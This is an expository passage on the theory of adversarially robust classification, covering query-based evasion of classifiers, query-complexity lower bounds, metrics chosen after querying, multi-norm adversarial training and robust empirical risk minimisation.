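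The adversary takes a string and changes every 0 among the first conjunction's 20 bits to 1. In 59% of strings, at least ten of those bits are already 1, so ten flips are enough. The altered string has label 1 under the first rule and almost certainly label 0 under the second. Either answer from the classifier is then wrong under one of the rules, so its error is at least 29% under at least one of them.

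For n = 1,000, where log₂ n is about 10, the learner would need about a million examples before strings labelled 1 started to appear. That is roughly n², which is large but polynomial. With a budget of 32 flips, close to √n, the same argument applies to conjunctions of 64 bits, and the learner would need on the order of 10^19 examples.

Below the threshold, the learner succeeds whether the conjunction is short or long. If it is short, strings with label 1 are common enough to identify it exactly, because a bit that is 0 in any of them can't belong to the conjunction. If it is long, the adversary can almost never set all of its bits to 1. For a conjunction of 60 bits, ten flips are enough for only about one random string in 12 million, so always answering 0 is nearly robust.

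These results depend on the distribution. Gourdeau extends the positive result from uniform strings to distributions in which neighbouring strings have similar probabilities. Without any such assumption, even a single flip defeats every learner for all but trivial classes, as the earlier example of two bits that always agree showed. In that example, flipping one bit turns a common string into one that never occurs, which the assumption rules out.

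Even if the learner can ask for the true labels of strings close to its training examples, the number of examples it needs to learn conjunctions robustly on uniformly distributed strings grows exponentially with the budget. A stronger kind of query lets the learner check whether its current classifier agrees with the true rule everywhere within some distance of a training example, and get a counterexample if it doesn't. Gourdeau gives algorithms that use these queries to learn robustly on every distribution when that distance equals the adversary's budget, but distribution-free robust learning remains impossible for a wide variety of classes if the distance is any smaller.

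## Stating what the adversary can learn from queries

A classifier can have a high robust error and still be hard to attack, because the adversary may not know which changes cause errors. In the unit interval example, a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 has a robust error of 0 at a budget of 0.1. Suppose training leaves it wrongly outputting 1 on a stretch of width 0.0004 somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3. Class 0 has 60% of the probability, spread over [0, 0.4], so only 0.06% of unaltered inputs fall in this stretch. But the adversary can move any class 0 input within 0.1 of the stretch into it, which raises the robust error to 30%.

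An adversary that knows where the stretch lies can cause all of these errors. Without that knowledge, it must search 500 possible positions, and a query that returns 0 rules out only one. If every position is equally likely, the search takes about 250 queries on average.

The robust error is 30% in both cases because it measures only whether harmful changes exist, not how hard they are to find. In *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) observe that theorists have mostly studied whether such changes exist. They suggest that a learner could also count as successful if harmful changes exist but are hard to find. Such a claim has to state what access the adversary has to the classifier.

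### Levels of access

The table shows what an adversary who knows that the threshold is between 0.4 and 0.6 gains from each level of access to a threshold classifier on the interval.

| Access | What the adversary sees | What it can find out about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| No queries | Nothing beyond its prior knowledge | Nothing more |
| Label feedback | The predicted class for each query | Its position to within 0.0002, from ten queries |
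| Score feedback | Also the confidence in each class | Its exact position, from two queries, if the scores follow a logistic curve |
| Full knowledge | All parameters | Its exact position, without queries |

With a logistic curve, the log-odds of class 1 at input x are k(x − t), where t is the threshold and k the steepness. Scores at two different inputs are enough to find both. If the log-odds are −1 at 0.45 and 3 at 0.65, then k is 20 and t is 0.5. Labels give far less information per query. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) proves a lower bound on the number of queries needed to attack a language model, and the bound is inversely proportional to the information each answer leaks. Still, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) showed that labels are enough to attack ordinary image networks. In *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), the adversary gets labels or scores but has no access to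 the parameters or the training data, which is a typical threat model for classifiers offered as an online service.

The level of access alone doesn't determine what an adversary can do. A claim also needs to specify:

- The query limit, and whether it applies to each attacked input or to the whole attack. A limit per account may not restrict the adversary much. The attackers in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) can spread their queries over several accounts and hide them among harmless ones.
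- What the adversary knows in advance about the data distribution, the training method and the training examples.
- Whether queries may adapt to earlier answers. Ten adaptive queries can locate the threshold as precisely as 1,023 queries fixed in advance.
- Which inputs the adversary may query. Some theorems allow any list of feature values, but a spammer may not know which features the filter uses.

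### Locating a threshold

The ten label queries on the interval are a binary search. The adversary queries the midpoint, 0.5, and gets the answer 1, so the threshold is at or below 0.5. It then queries 0.45 and gets 0, so the threshold is above 0.45. Each query halves the remaining interval, and after ten queries its width is

0.2 / 2^10 ≈ 0.0002.

The adversary now knows that the threshold is above 0.4998 and no higher than 0.5. To make the classifier mislabel an input at 0.35, the adversary moves the input to 0.5, the smallest change it knows will work. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) note in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that no other strategy needs fewer queries in the worst case.

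Here queries let the adversary make smaller changes but not cause more errors. At a budget of 0.2, it can push every input by the full budget towards the other class, which produces the entire robust error of 25% without any queries, wherever the threshold lies. Queries help an adversary that wants to keep each change small, as a spammer does, or one that doesn't know which way to push.

### Learning a linear boundary

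With many features, the direction is the main thing the adversary has to learn. A linear classifier with d features gives label 1 when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. Lowd and Meek showed how to learn its weights from label queries, starting from one input of each label:

1. Take the input with label 1 and change its features one at a time to match the input with label 0. When the label changes, the feature just changed must have a non-zero weight. This takes at most d queries.
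2. Use binary search along this feature to find a point with label 0 very close to the boundary.
3. Move one unit further from the boundary along the same feature. Then, for every other feature, search for the distance that takes the input back across the boundary.

Doubling a feature's weight halves the change needed in that feature to cross the boundary. If the input crosses the boundary after a move of 1 in the first feature, 2 in the second, or 0.5 in the third, their weights are in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 2. When the perturbation budget treats all features equally, the adversary should change the third. With one search per feature and ten queries per search, a classifier with 3,072 features requires about 31,000 queries. After that, the adversary knows the boundary almost exactly and can compute the most damaging change under any norm.

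Features that can only be present or absent, such as words in an email, are harder. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether such a feature can affect the label is NP-complete, so no efficient method is known. An adversary can still find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tested this attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. Against one of them, an adversary with a list of 23,000 dictionary words needed a median of 261,000 queries and 23 changed words. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians were 25,000 queries and 34 changed words. These medians exclude the 16% of runs against this filter in which the adversary never found a word that affected the label.

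Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to classifiers for which one of the two classes forms a convex region, meaning that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the blocked messages form such a region, and the adversary is looking for the message that passes the filter and is closest in ℓ1 distance to the one it wants to send. The ℓ1 ball of radius C around the original message has 2d corners, each of which differs from the original in a single feature. If the filter blocks all the corners, it also blocks the rest of the ball because the region is convex, so any message that passes is at least C away. If a corner passes, the minimum distance is at most C. The adversary can therefore find the minimum distance by binary search on C.

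For example, suppose there are 1,000 features and the adversary knows the minimum cost only to within a factor of 1,000. Ten rounds of at most 2,000 queries each narrow the estimate to within 1%. Nelson and colleagues give a faster version and prove that every method needs at least d queries in the worst case, where d is the number of features (1,000 here). Learning the whole boundary of a general convex region can take a number of queries exponential in d, so evading a classifier can take far fewer queries than copying it.

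The number of queries needed depends heavily on the metric. A Euclidean ball has no corners, and finding a nearly minimal change under Euclidean cost can take exponentially many queries. If the messages that pass form the convex region instead, the algorithm for ℓ1 cost needs on the order of d^5 queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in the number of features d, but comes to about 10^15 when d is 1,000.

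### Query complexity

These algorithms show how many queries are enough for particular classifiers. To prove that a classifier is hard to attack, a defender needs a lower bound on the number of queries that holds for every algorithm. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) defines the quantity to bound.

Their adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm. It doesn't know the training examples or any random choices made during training. It submits up to q label queries, which may adapt to earlier answers. It then has to output a perturbation function, a rule that moves every possible input by at most the budget, and gets no further queries. The attack succeeds if the rule causes at least half the errors that a white-box adversary could cause. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some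 adversary achieves

Pr[error under attack ≥ ½ · robust error] ≥ 0.99,

where the probability is over random training sets. If the robust error is 30%, for example, the adversary must cause an error of at least 15%. A more general version replaces one half with any other share and 0.99 with any success probability 1 − κ.

A query complexity of 0 can mean either that the classifier has no robust error to exploit or that one perturbation function works for every training set, as the full push does against thresholds on the interval.

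The main theorem gives a lower bound in terms of how unpredictable the decision boundary is, which Głuch and Urbanke describe as its entropy. Let P be the highest probability with which any single perturbation function, fixed in advance, does half the possible damage to the trained classifier. Then

query complexity ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/P).

If training can produce many different boundaries and no perturbation function works for more than a few of them, P is small and the bound is high. The proof represents the adversary as a decision tree:

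1. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers.
2. After each sequence, the adversary outputs one fixed perturbation function, which succeeds with probability at most P.
3. The total probability of success is therefore at most 2^q · P. For this to reach 1 − κ, q must be at least log₂((1 − κ)/P).

Głuch and Urbanke use a property of entropy for the last step, but counting the sequences gives the same result.

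The bound is weak for the classifier with the hidden flaw. To do half the damage, a perturbation function must move 15% of all inputs into the flawed stretch. Class 0 has only 60% of the probability, so one function can cover at most four of the 500 positions, and P is at most 0.8%. With κ = 1%, the theorem gives a minimum of 7 queries, but the true number is about 490, because nearly every answer is 0 and eliminates only one position. The bound is so low because it allows for every answer halving the remaining options, as in the search for a threshold.

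### Bounds for particular learning algorithms

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Głuch and Urbanke analyse it on two parallel line segments of length m in the plane, one for each class, with 2m training examples in total. By chance, some stretches of a segment contain no training examples, and a point there may be closest to an example on the other segment and so be misclassified. Distant gaps are unrelated, so the adversary learns almost nothing about the rest of the segments from a query in one place. The number of queries it needs therefore grows at least in proportion to m. This bound applies to an adversary that must cause nearly all the white-box damage, but not to one that needs to cause only half. The exact share required for the bound depends on the distance between the segments.

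A linear classifier trained on the same data by ERM is much easier to attack. An attacker can find two points on its boundary with two binary searches, and the number of queries doesn't depend on m. A support vector machine places the line as far as possible from both classes. Once m is large enough, its robust error is 0 at the theorem's budget, which is a tenth of the distance between the segments. A high query complexity therefore doesn't show that a classifier is the most robust choice, since the nearest-neighbour classifier still has errors at this budget, even though they take many queries to find.

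Głuch and Urbanke study quadratic networks, which have one hidden layer that squares its inputs, on the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, with radii 1 and 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network trained on a million examples had an estimated ordinary error of about 1 in 10^20, but an adversary could cause errors on half of all inputs by moving them a distance of about 0.18.

The boundary of such a network is an ellipsoid, described by about d² numbers, so Głuch and Urbanke expect that about d² queries are enough for an attack. They argue for a lower bound of order d, but prove it only for a simplified model. In that model, the errors form a single cap that covers 1% of one sphere and points in a random direction, and the adversary must again do nearly all the possible damage. The bound is a conjecture for the actual networks.

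Another of their theorems links query complexity to accuracy. Suppose the ordinary error is at most δ, the robust error is at least η, and no input within the budget of the data has a probability of more than Cδ of being one that the trained classifier gets wrong. A perturbation function fixed in advance then causes an average error of at most about Cδ, so it rarely reaches η/2. The main theorem gives

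query complexity ≥ log₂(η/(3Cδ)).

With C = 1 and a robust error of 50%, the bound is 5 queries when the ordinary error is 1%, and still only 64 when it is 1 in 10^20.

Głuch and Urbanke also describe a general defence that adds randomness to any existing classifier and at most doubles its ordinary error. Against this defence, the adversary needs a number of queries of at least the order of

s/(√d · r),

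where s is the distance between the classes and r is the budget, both Euclidean. To guarantee about 100 queries in 10,000 dimensions, the budget must be about one ten-thousandth of the distance between the classes, if the unstated constant is 1. This is a far smaller budget than most applications need.

### An adversary that must find every adversarial example

Ashtiani and colleagues define a perfect adversary, which receives n inputs and must return a harmful change for every input that has one. If 30 of 100 inputs are vulnerable, it must find changes for all 30, whereas an adversary that had to do only half the damage would need 15. They call an adversary efficient if its number of queries grows in proportion to n.

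Whether an efficient perfect adversary exists depends on the metric. Suppose the classifier can be any straight line dividing the plane. Under ℓ1, the ball around an input is a diamond, and if the line cuts it, at least one corner is on the opposite side from the centre, so querying the input and the four corners is enough. Under Euclidean distance, for any fixed number of queries, the line can cut off a sliver of the disc so thin that it contains none of the queried points.

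Ashtiani and colleagues prove that, with an efficient perfect adversary, robust learning needs almost as few examples as ordinary learning. They assume that some classifier in the class has a robust error of 0, that the adversary queries only permitted changes to the given inputs, and that a few examples are enough to reconstruct a classifier in the class that fits the whole sample. The learner adds the adversary's queries and their labels to the training set. Any classifier that matches all these labels gives the adversary the same answers, so the adversary finds the same vulnerable inputs. Robust learning then becomes ordinary learning on a somewhat larger training set.

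Conversely, where robust learning needs far more examples than this, finding every adversarial example must take many queries. Ashtiani and colleagues take this as a sign that the difficulty of robust learning may matter less against adversaries that can make only a few queries. But the theorem covers only perfect adversaries, and few attackers need to find every adversarial example. An attacker that finds only half of them may need far fewer queries.

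### What the lower bounds leave open

An adversary that knows the training set may need no queries. Głuch and Urbanke point out that if the learning algorithm is deterministic, the adversary can run it on the same examples and obtain an identical classifier. This is a realistic threat for classifiers trained on public data. Random choices during training prevent an exact copy, but an adversary can often train a similar network and use it to find changes to inputs that also fool the original.

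A high query complexity means only that no attack with fewer queries reaches a success probability of 99%. Such attacks can still succeed often. Against the classifier with the hidden flaw, for example, an attack with 250 queries succeeds about half the time. An attack also counts as a failure if it causes slightly less than half the possible damage, even though that can still be a lot of damage when the robust error is close to 100%.

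The bounds assume the classifier returns only labels, so they don't apply if it also reveals its scores. They also don't limit an attacker who wants only one particular input to be misclassified. In a later paper, *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness* (2021), Głuch and Urbanke acknowledge that such results show security only for some synthetic distributions.

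### Why a query limit does not replace a budget

The adversary that swaps each input for a stored one from the other class needs no queries, so a query limit doesn't stop it. Similarly, in Lowd and Meek's framework, if every message is equally good for the spammer, any message known to pass is optimal and no search is needed. The general defence of Głuch and Urbanke has the same limitation. If the budget r equals the distance s between the classes, its guarantee falls to the order of 1/√d queries, which is less than one when the dimension d is large.

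Limiting the adversary's computation doesn't stop it either, since looking up a stored input takes almost no computation. Such limits can help when the adversary must stay within a perturbation budget. The 2021 paper cites learning problems, constructed by Garg and colleagues, on which an adversary with unlimited computing power succeeds but every polynomial-time adversary fails.

A limit on queries or computation can therefore strengthen a claim that already has a metric and a budget. For example, a defender might claim 80% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 by an adversary with at most 10,000 label queries per input. Without the 8/255 limit, the claim would be false for any problem with ten equally common classes, however few queries the adversary had.

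### Restricting the adversary's distribution instead

Głuch and Urbanke's 2021 paper explores an alternative to both a norm budget and a classifier that abstains. The adversary may return any input, however far from the original, but its inputs must follow a prescribed distribution. The idea comes from learning with equivalence queries, in which the learner presents a classifier and a teacher replies with an input drawn from the data distribution restricted to inputs the classifier gets wrong.

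These counterexamples are more informative than ordinary examples. If a classifier is wrong on 0.1% of inputs, a learner needs about 1,000 random examples to see one mistake, but every counterexample shows one. With a number of counterexamples proportional to the VC dimension d, the learner can train another classifier that is right on at least half of the first classifier's mistakes. It doesn't know on which inputs to trust the new classifier, so the algorithm combines many classifiers by a modified majority vote. To reach an error of ε with constant probability, it needs on the order of

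d · (log 1/ε)^9

queries, compared with d/ε examples in ordinary learning. The ninth power makes this a theoretical gain. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when ε is below about 1 in 10^15. Głuch and Urbanke believe that the true number is closer to d · log(1/ε), which would be an improvement at practical error rates too.

Głuch and Urbanke apply this to robustness by treating the adversary as the teacher. In each round, the learner shows the adversary a classifier and receives an input in return. With probability at least 2/3, either the learner reaches error ε within the stated number of rounds, or the adversary fails in some round to produce counterexamples with the required distribution. Głuch and Urbanke argue that if the task is too hard for the adversary to learn from so few examples, the adversary must fail in at least one round. This gives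 the defender a short list of classifiers, at least one of which the adversary cannot attack in the prescribed way.

The guarantee is much weaker than robustness within a norm ball. It doesn't identify which classifier on the list is safe. An adversary that finds one mistake and repeats it indefinitely fails to match the required distribution, even though its attack works every time. The required counterexamples all come from the data distribution, so errors on inputs that never occur naturally, such as those in the gap between the classes on the interval, don't count. Głuch and Urbanke state that their result does not provide a provable defence in real-world settings.

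## When the metric is chosen after the classifier has been queried

In the attacks described so far, queries helped the adversary search a perturbation set that the defender knew in advance. Döttling and colleagues study the case where the defender doesn't know the metric during training and the adversary uses queries to choose it. They construct a classification problem and a class of metrics with three properties:

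- If the learner knows the metric during training, a small model is enough for robust classification.
- A much larger model is robust under every metric in the class.
- If the adversary can query the classifier before it names a metric from the class, it can fool every small model.

The model is everything the learner passes to the classifier, such as a network's weights, and its size is measured in bits.

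### An example with three keys

The construction relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but decrypting it takes the secret key. Encryption uses fresh random numbers, so the same bit gives a different ciphertext each time. Otherwise, anyone could read an encrypted bit by encrypting 0 and 1 and comparing the results. If the scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm without the secret key can tell an encryption of 0 from an encryption of 1 noticeably better than by guessing.

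In the simplest version there are three key pairs, and an input of class b consists of three encryptions of b, one under each key. Each metric protects two of the three ciphertexts. Changing a protected ciphertext adds 1 to the distance, changing the other adds 1/3, and the total distance must stay below 1. The adversary can therefore replace only the unprotected ciphertext, for example with an encryption of the opposite class.

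Suppose the model has room for one secret key. If the learner is given a metric that protects ciphertexts 1 and 2, it stores key 1, and the classifier is always right. Without the metric, the learner still has to pick a key, say key 1 again. The adversary queries three inputs, each with a different ciphertext flipped to the opposite class, and finds that only the first flip changes the answer. It then chooses the metric that protects ciphertexts 2 and 3 and flips ciphertext 1 in every input, which makes the classifier always wrong. The other two ciphertexts still contain the correct class, but the classifier can't decrypt them with key 1.

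A model with all three keys can decrypt everything and take a majority vote, which is correct under every metric because the adversary can flip only one vote. With two keys, the classifier can answer when the two decrypted bits agree and guess at random when they don't. The adversary can then reduce its accuracy to 50% but no further. Always trusting the same key in a disagreement would be worse, because the adversary would choose a metric that leaves the ciphertext for that key unprotected.

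### Strong and weak robustness

The two-key classifier shows the difference between the paper's two definitions of robustness. A learner is strongly robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it produces a classifier C whose advantage under attack (its accuracy minus one half) is at least ε against every efficient adversary A within the budget, even one that knows the class and the secret keys.

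Weak robustness requires an advantage of more than ε without an attack. In addition, for each class b and every efficient adversary, the two probabilities

Pr[C(x) = b] for genuine inputs x of class b, and
Pr[C(A(x)) = b] for inputs x of the other class

must differ by more than γ, so that altered inputs of one class don't pass for genuine inputs of the other.

| Secret keys in the model | Metric known during training | Metric chosen after queries |
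|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strongly robust | Not robust |
| 2 | Strongly robust | Weakly robust only |
| 3 | Strongly robust | Strongly robust |

With two keys, the classifier gives label b to every genuine input of class b, but to only half of the altered inputs of the other class. This 50-percentage-point gap makes it weakly robust. It isn't strongly robust, because 50% accuracy is no better than guessing.

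Strong robustness implies weak robustness. If an adversary could make altered inputs of class 0 pass for class 1, it could leave inputs of class 1 unchanged, and the classifier would have no advantage when measured on both classes together. The theorem's positive results achieve strong robustness, and its negative result rules out even weak robustness.

### The general construction

The full problem has n key pairs, and the features of an input of class b are n encryptions of b. The metrics are weighted Hamming distances. For any set T that contains more than half of the features, the metric Δ_T gives weight 1 to each feature in T and weight 1/n to each of the others. The adversary can change all the features outside T together, because their weights add up to less than 1, but it can't change any feature in T. A model with all n secret keys is robust under every such metric, since most of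 the decrypted bits are always correct.

The secret keys have to be very large, or the learner could store them all. For example, 10,000 keys of 256 bits each would fit into 320 kilobytes. Size alone is not enough, because part of a large key might be enough to decrypt, or the key might be compressible. Döttling and colleagues therefore use big-key encryption, in which each secret key contains ℓ random bits but public keys and ciphertexts stay short. They build a scheme from standard cryptographic assumptions with a property they call key-knowledge security, which means that if stored information about a secret key helps an efficient algorithm tell encryptions of 0 from encryptions of 1, then another efficient algorithm can extract the whole key from that information.

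This limits how many features a classifier can use. If it depended on k + 1 features, one could extract k + 1 keys from its model, which total (k + 1)·ℓ random bits. Random bits can't be compressed, so the model would have to be about that large.

A learner can't work out secret keys from ciphertexts, so the construction supplies them through the training examples. It treats the keys as the coefficients of a polynomial and adds one point on the polynomial to each example. With enough examples, the learner can reconstruct the polynomial and read off the keys.

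### The query attack

The adversary has all the public keys, so it can produce as many genuine or altered inputs as it likes. It uses them to find out which features the classifier depends on:

1. Query genuine inputs and estimate how often the classifier is right, to within a small error γ. This takes on the order of 1/γ² queries.
2. Make new inputs in which feature 1 encrypts the wrong class, and estimate the accuracy again.
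3. If the estimates differ by less than 3γ, keep feature 1 flipped in all later tests. Otherwise, restore it and add it to a list J of features on which the classifier depends.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining feature.

At the end, the classifier still performs almost as well as at the start, even though every feature outside J encrypts the wrong class. To attack an input of class 0, the adversary replaces the features in J with encryptions of 1. The result looks exactly like the final test inputs for class 1: the features in J encrypt 1 and all others encrypt 0. The classifier therefore answers 1 about as often as it does for genuine inputs of class 1. Finally, the adversary names a metric Δ_T whose protected set T contains no feature from J. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix seems to confuse the two sets, since it alters the features that the classifier ignores. The outline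 in the main text alters the right ones.)

Suppose there are seven features, each metric protects four of them, and the classifier takes a majority vote of features 1, 2 and 3. Flipping feature 1 doesn't change the answer, because the other two outvote it, so the adversary leaves it flipped. Flipping feature 2 as well changes the answer, so the adversary restores it and adds it to J. The same happens with feature 3, while features 4 to 7 have no effect. J therefore contains features 2 and 3, and flipping only these two changes the answer. The adversary can then choose the metric that protects features 1, 4, 5 and 6, which leaves 2 and 3 unprotected. It keeps the harmless flips because testing each feature separately would have shown no effect.

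The attack is efficient in theory, but it can still take a huge number of queries. Each flip the adversary keeps can change the accuracy by up to 5γ. With 10,000 features, keeping the total change below 0.1 requires γ = 0.000002, or about 2.5 × 10^11 queries per estimate and 2.5 × 10^15 in all. At a million queries per second, this would take about 80 years. Such precision is necessary only for classifiers that depend slightly on many features. If a classifier decrypts some features and takes a majority vote, one query per feature is enough.

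### Model sizes

The paper gives an example with n = 10^4 features, keys of ℓ = 10^10 bits and a security parameter of 1,000, which sets the size of each ciphertext.

| Quantity | Formula | Size in bits | In bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input | 1,000 · n | 10^7 | 1.25 MB |
| Robust model for one known metric | ℓ | 10^10 | 1.25 GB |
| Models below this size fail if the metric is chosen late | n·ℓ/2 | 5 × 10^13 | 6.25 TB |
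| Robust model for every metric | n·ℓ | 10^14 | 12.5 TB |

The paper gives 2.5 × 10^12 as the size below which models fail, but its theorem gives 5 × 10^13, 20 times as large. The example also sets a parameter k to n/4, and k·ℓ would be 2.5 × 10^13, so the printed figure may be this value with an error in the exponent. With either figure, the model must be thousands of times larger when the metric isn't known in advance.

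### How far the result reaches

The bound depends on the limit on model size. Without that limit, the learner could store all its training examples and postpone training until the metric is known. Döttling and colleagues reply that such a model doesn't condense its data, which is what learning is supposed to do. But a defender with enough storage can still use one, and storing the keys takes less space than storing the examples. In the numerical example, the learner needs about 10^11 examples of 10^7 bits each, or 10^18 bits, to reconstruct the keys, while the keys themselves take up only 10^14 bits.

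The task is also artificial. Natural data sets do not consist of encrypted copies of their own labels, and in the construction, one key does not help at all to decrypt a ciphertext made under another. Features of photographs overlap far more, so a network that withstands one kind of change may partly withstand others. The theorem proves that no training method can always produce a compact classifier that is robust under whichever metric turns out to matter. Experiments are needed to measure how much robustness carries over between metrics on real images.

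### Networks trained for one metric

As motivation, Döttling and colleagues cite *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Sharma and Chen, 2017), an early paper that used ℓ1-based changes to attack a well-known network trained against ℓ∞ changes. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect for twelve kinds of change to CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the accuracy of two networks, one trained against ℓ2 changes with a budget of 0.5 and the other against ℓ∞ changes with a budget of 8/255.

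| Test | Trained against ℓ2 | Trained against ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.1% | 85.5% |
| ℓ2 changes | 70.0% | 59.4% |
| ℓ∞ changes | 29.4% | 51.0% |
| Colour shifts | 33.7% | 56.3% |
| Small spatial distortions | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| Worst of all twelve for each image | 0.1% | 1.3% |

An adversary that must choose one kind of change for all images, as in the theorem, would choose spatial distortions and leave the ℓ∞ network with 6.3% accuracy. If it can choose a different kind for each image, accuracy falls to 1.3%. This is the union accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted change of every kind. It cannot exceed the lowest accuracy for a single kind, so reporting it also accounts for an adversary that chooses its metric after querying the classifier, provided that the metric is one of those included in the union.

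The gap is also large when the list contains only norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, and found that their worst-case accuracy over several norms was on average 23.5 percentage points below their ℓ∞ accuracy. Networks trained against ℓ∞ changes were consistently weakest against ℓ1 changes.

### Training against several metrics

A defender who can list the possible metrics can train against all of them. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) describes three common ways to do this. For each training image, the learner can use the most damaging change across all norms, the average over the norms, or a change in one randomly chosen norm. The first usually gives the best union accuracy, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered images and requires a separate attack for every norm. When Dai and colleagues trained networks against four kinds of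 change, using the most damaging one reached 37.4% union accuracy in 61 hours, while choosing one at random reached 30.8% in 13 hours.

Training for robustness to one norm can also reduce robustness to another. Jiang and Singh found that a network trained against ℓ∞ changes lost much of its ℓ∞ robustness after a single pass of ℓ1 training over the data. Their method penalises differences between the network's outputs for the two kinds of altered image. It reached a union accuracy of up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet across ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several specialised networks, reports 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 37.52% for the better of two earlier methods.

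High union accuracy doesn't guarantee robustness to combinations of changes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, considered an adversary that mixes two kinds of change, such as a small rotation and a little ℓ∞ noise. They proved that mixing ℓ∞ and spatial changes can be stronger than using either kind alone. For locally linear classifiers, however, they proved that mixing changes from different norms gives the adversary no extra power.

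If a new kind of attack appears after deployment, the defender can train the existing network further, but the network may lose some of its earlier robustness. In one experiment by Dai and colleagues, further training against spatial distortions alone reduced accuracy under ℓ2 changes from 69.7% to 45.5%. Penalising large shifts in the network's outputs throughout training limited the fall to 7.6 points. The same penalty gives only limited protection against kinds of change that were not used in training. Across all twelve kinds, no network trained against a single norm exceeded a union accuracy of 8.4%, with or without such penalties.

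### Learning with an uncertain perturbation set

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023) study when a learner can succeed if it is given only a list of possible perturbation sets. In the easiest case the sets are nested, as when the metric is known but the budget isn't. Lechner et al. prove that any class of finite VC dimension is then learnable, provided that some classifier in it has no robust error under the true budget. The learner looks for the classifier in the class that withstands the largest budget on the training data. That budget is at least as large as the true one. In the unit interval example, this classifier is the threshold at 0.5, which withstands every budget up to 0.1.

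Without a perfect classifier, the learner can fail even when the perturbation sets are nested. On the interval, the best threshold is 0.6 for a budget of 0.2 but 0.65 for a budget of 0.25. The training data are the same in both cases, so the learner can't use them to determine which threshold to choose.

Learning from examples alone can fail with only two nested families, even if a perfect classifier exists. Suppose half of the inputs are at −3 with label 1 and half at 3 with label 0, and the classifier gives label 1 up to some threshold. In the first case, the adversary can move the left input by less than 4 and the right one by less than 2, so only a threshold at 1 is perfect. In the second case, these limits are swapped, so only a threshold at −1 is perfect. The examples are the same in both cases, and every threshold has a robust error of at least 50% in one of them.

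One remedy is to give the learner a perfect attack oracle, which takes any classifier and input and either returns a permitted change that alters the classifier's answer or confirms that there is none. The learner can train one classifier for each nested family and use the oracle to choose between them. This covers balls of unknown size in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞, since each norm gives one nested family. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, earlier used such an oracle without any list of possible sets, but their guarantee covers fewer classes of classifiers and excludes thresholds on a line.

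A learner can also discover the perturbation set from its mistakes. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) studies a learner that labels altered inputs one at a time and sees the original input and its true label after each answer. The learner runs one prediction method for each possible perturbation set, predicts the majority label, and drops every method that errs. When none are left, it starts again with all of them. If the method for the true set makes at most L mistakes, the learner makes at most (L + 1)·log₂ N mistakes, where N is the number of possible sets. With L = 5 and 1,000 sets, the bound is about 60 mistakes.

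Both approaches require the adversary's perturbation set to stay the same while the learner gathers information. They don't help against an adversary that chooses its metric only after training ends.

Abstention, the other remedy that Lechner and colleagues propose, can help even then. In their example, the learner trains both thresholds and abstains between −1 and 1, where they disagree. It never gives a wrong label in either case, and abstentions on altered inputs don't count as errors. The same is true for encrypted labels if a classifier uses two of the three keys and abstains whenever the decrypted bits disagree. It never gives a wrong label, whichever metric the adversary names. With n keys, it needs just over half of them, because the adversary can't change that many features. This reduces the model in the numerical example from 12.5 to about 6.25 terabytes, but the adversary can still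 force the classifier to abstain on every input.

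## Training a classifier against a fixed budget

A defender who has settled on a metric and a budget can build both into training. Where ERM minimises mistakes on the training examples, robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM) minimises the number of training examples that some permitted perturbation can make the classifier get wrong. Given m examples, it minimises the robust training error

(1/m) · sum over i of [max over z in U(x_i) of 1[h(z) ≠ y_i]],

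where 1[h(z) ≠ y_i] equals 1 if h mislabels z and 0 otherwise.

The earlier training inputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, with labels 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1. ERM may return any cut between 0.4 and 0.7. With a budget of 0.1, the adversary can move 0.4 up to 0.5 and 0.7 down to 0.6, so RERM returns a cut between 0.5 and 0.6, which misclassifies only the input at 0.2. With a budget of 0.2, the ranges around 0.4 and 0.7 overlap, and every cut has a robust training error of at least 40%.

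### Adversarial training

RERM is impractical for neural networks. The number of errors stays constant under most small changes to the weights, so it has no useful gradient, and finding the worst permitted z is a hard problem in itself. Adversarial training is the usual approximation. It replaces the error count with a smooth loss, such as cross-entropy, and looks for network parameters θ that solve

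min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over z in U(x) of loss(θ, z, y)].

Each update has two parts:

1. The inner search looks for the permitted z with the highest loss. For an ℓ∞ budget r, it starts at or near x and repeats the projected-gradient step z ← P(z + α · sign(gradient of the loss at z)). Here α is the step size, and P moves any pixel value that is more than r from its original value back to the nearest permitted one.
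2. The outer update changes θ to reduce the loss at the z that the search found, exactly as if z were an ordinary training example with label y.

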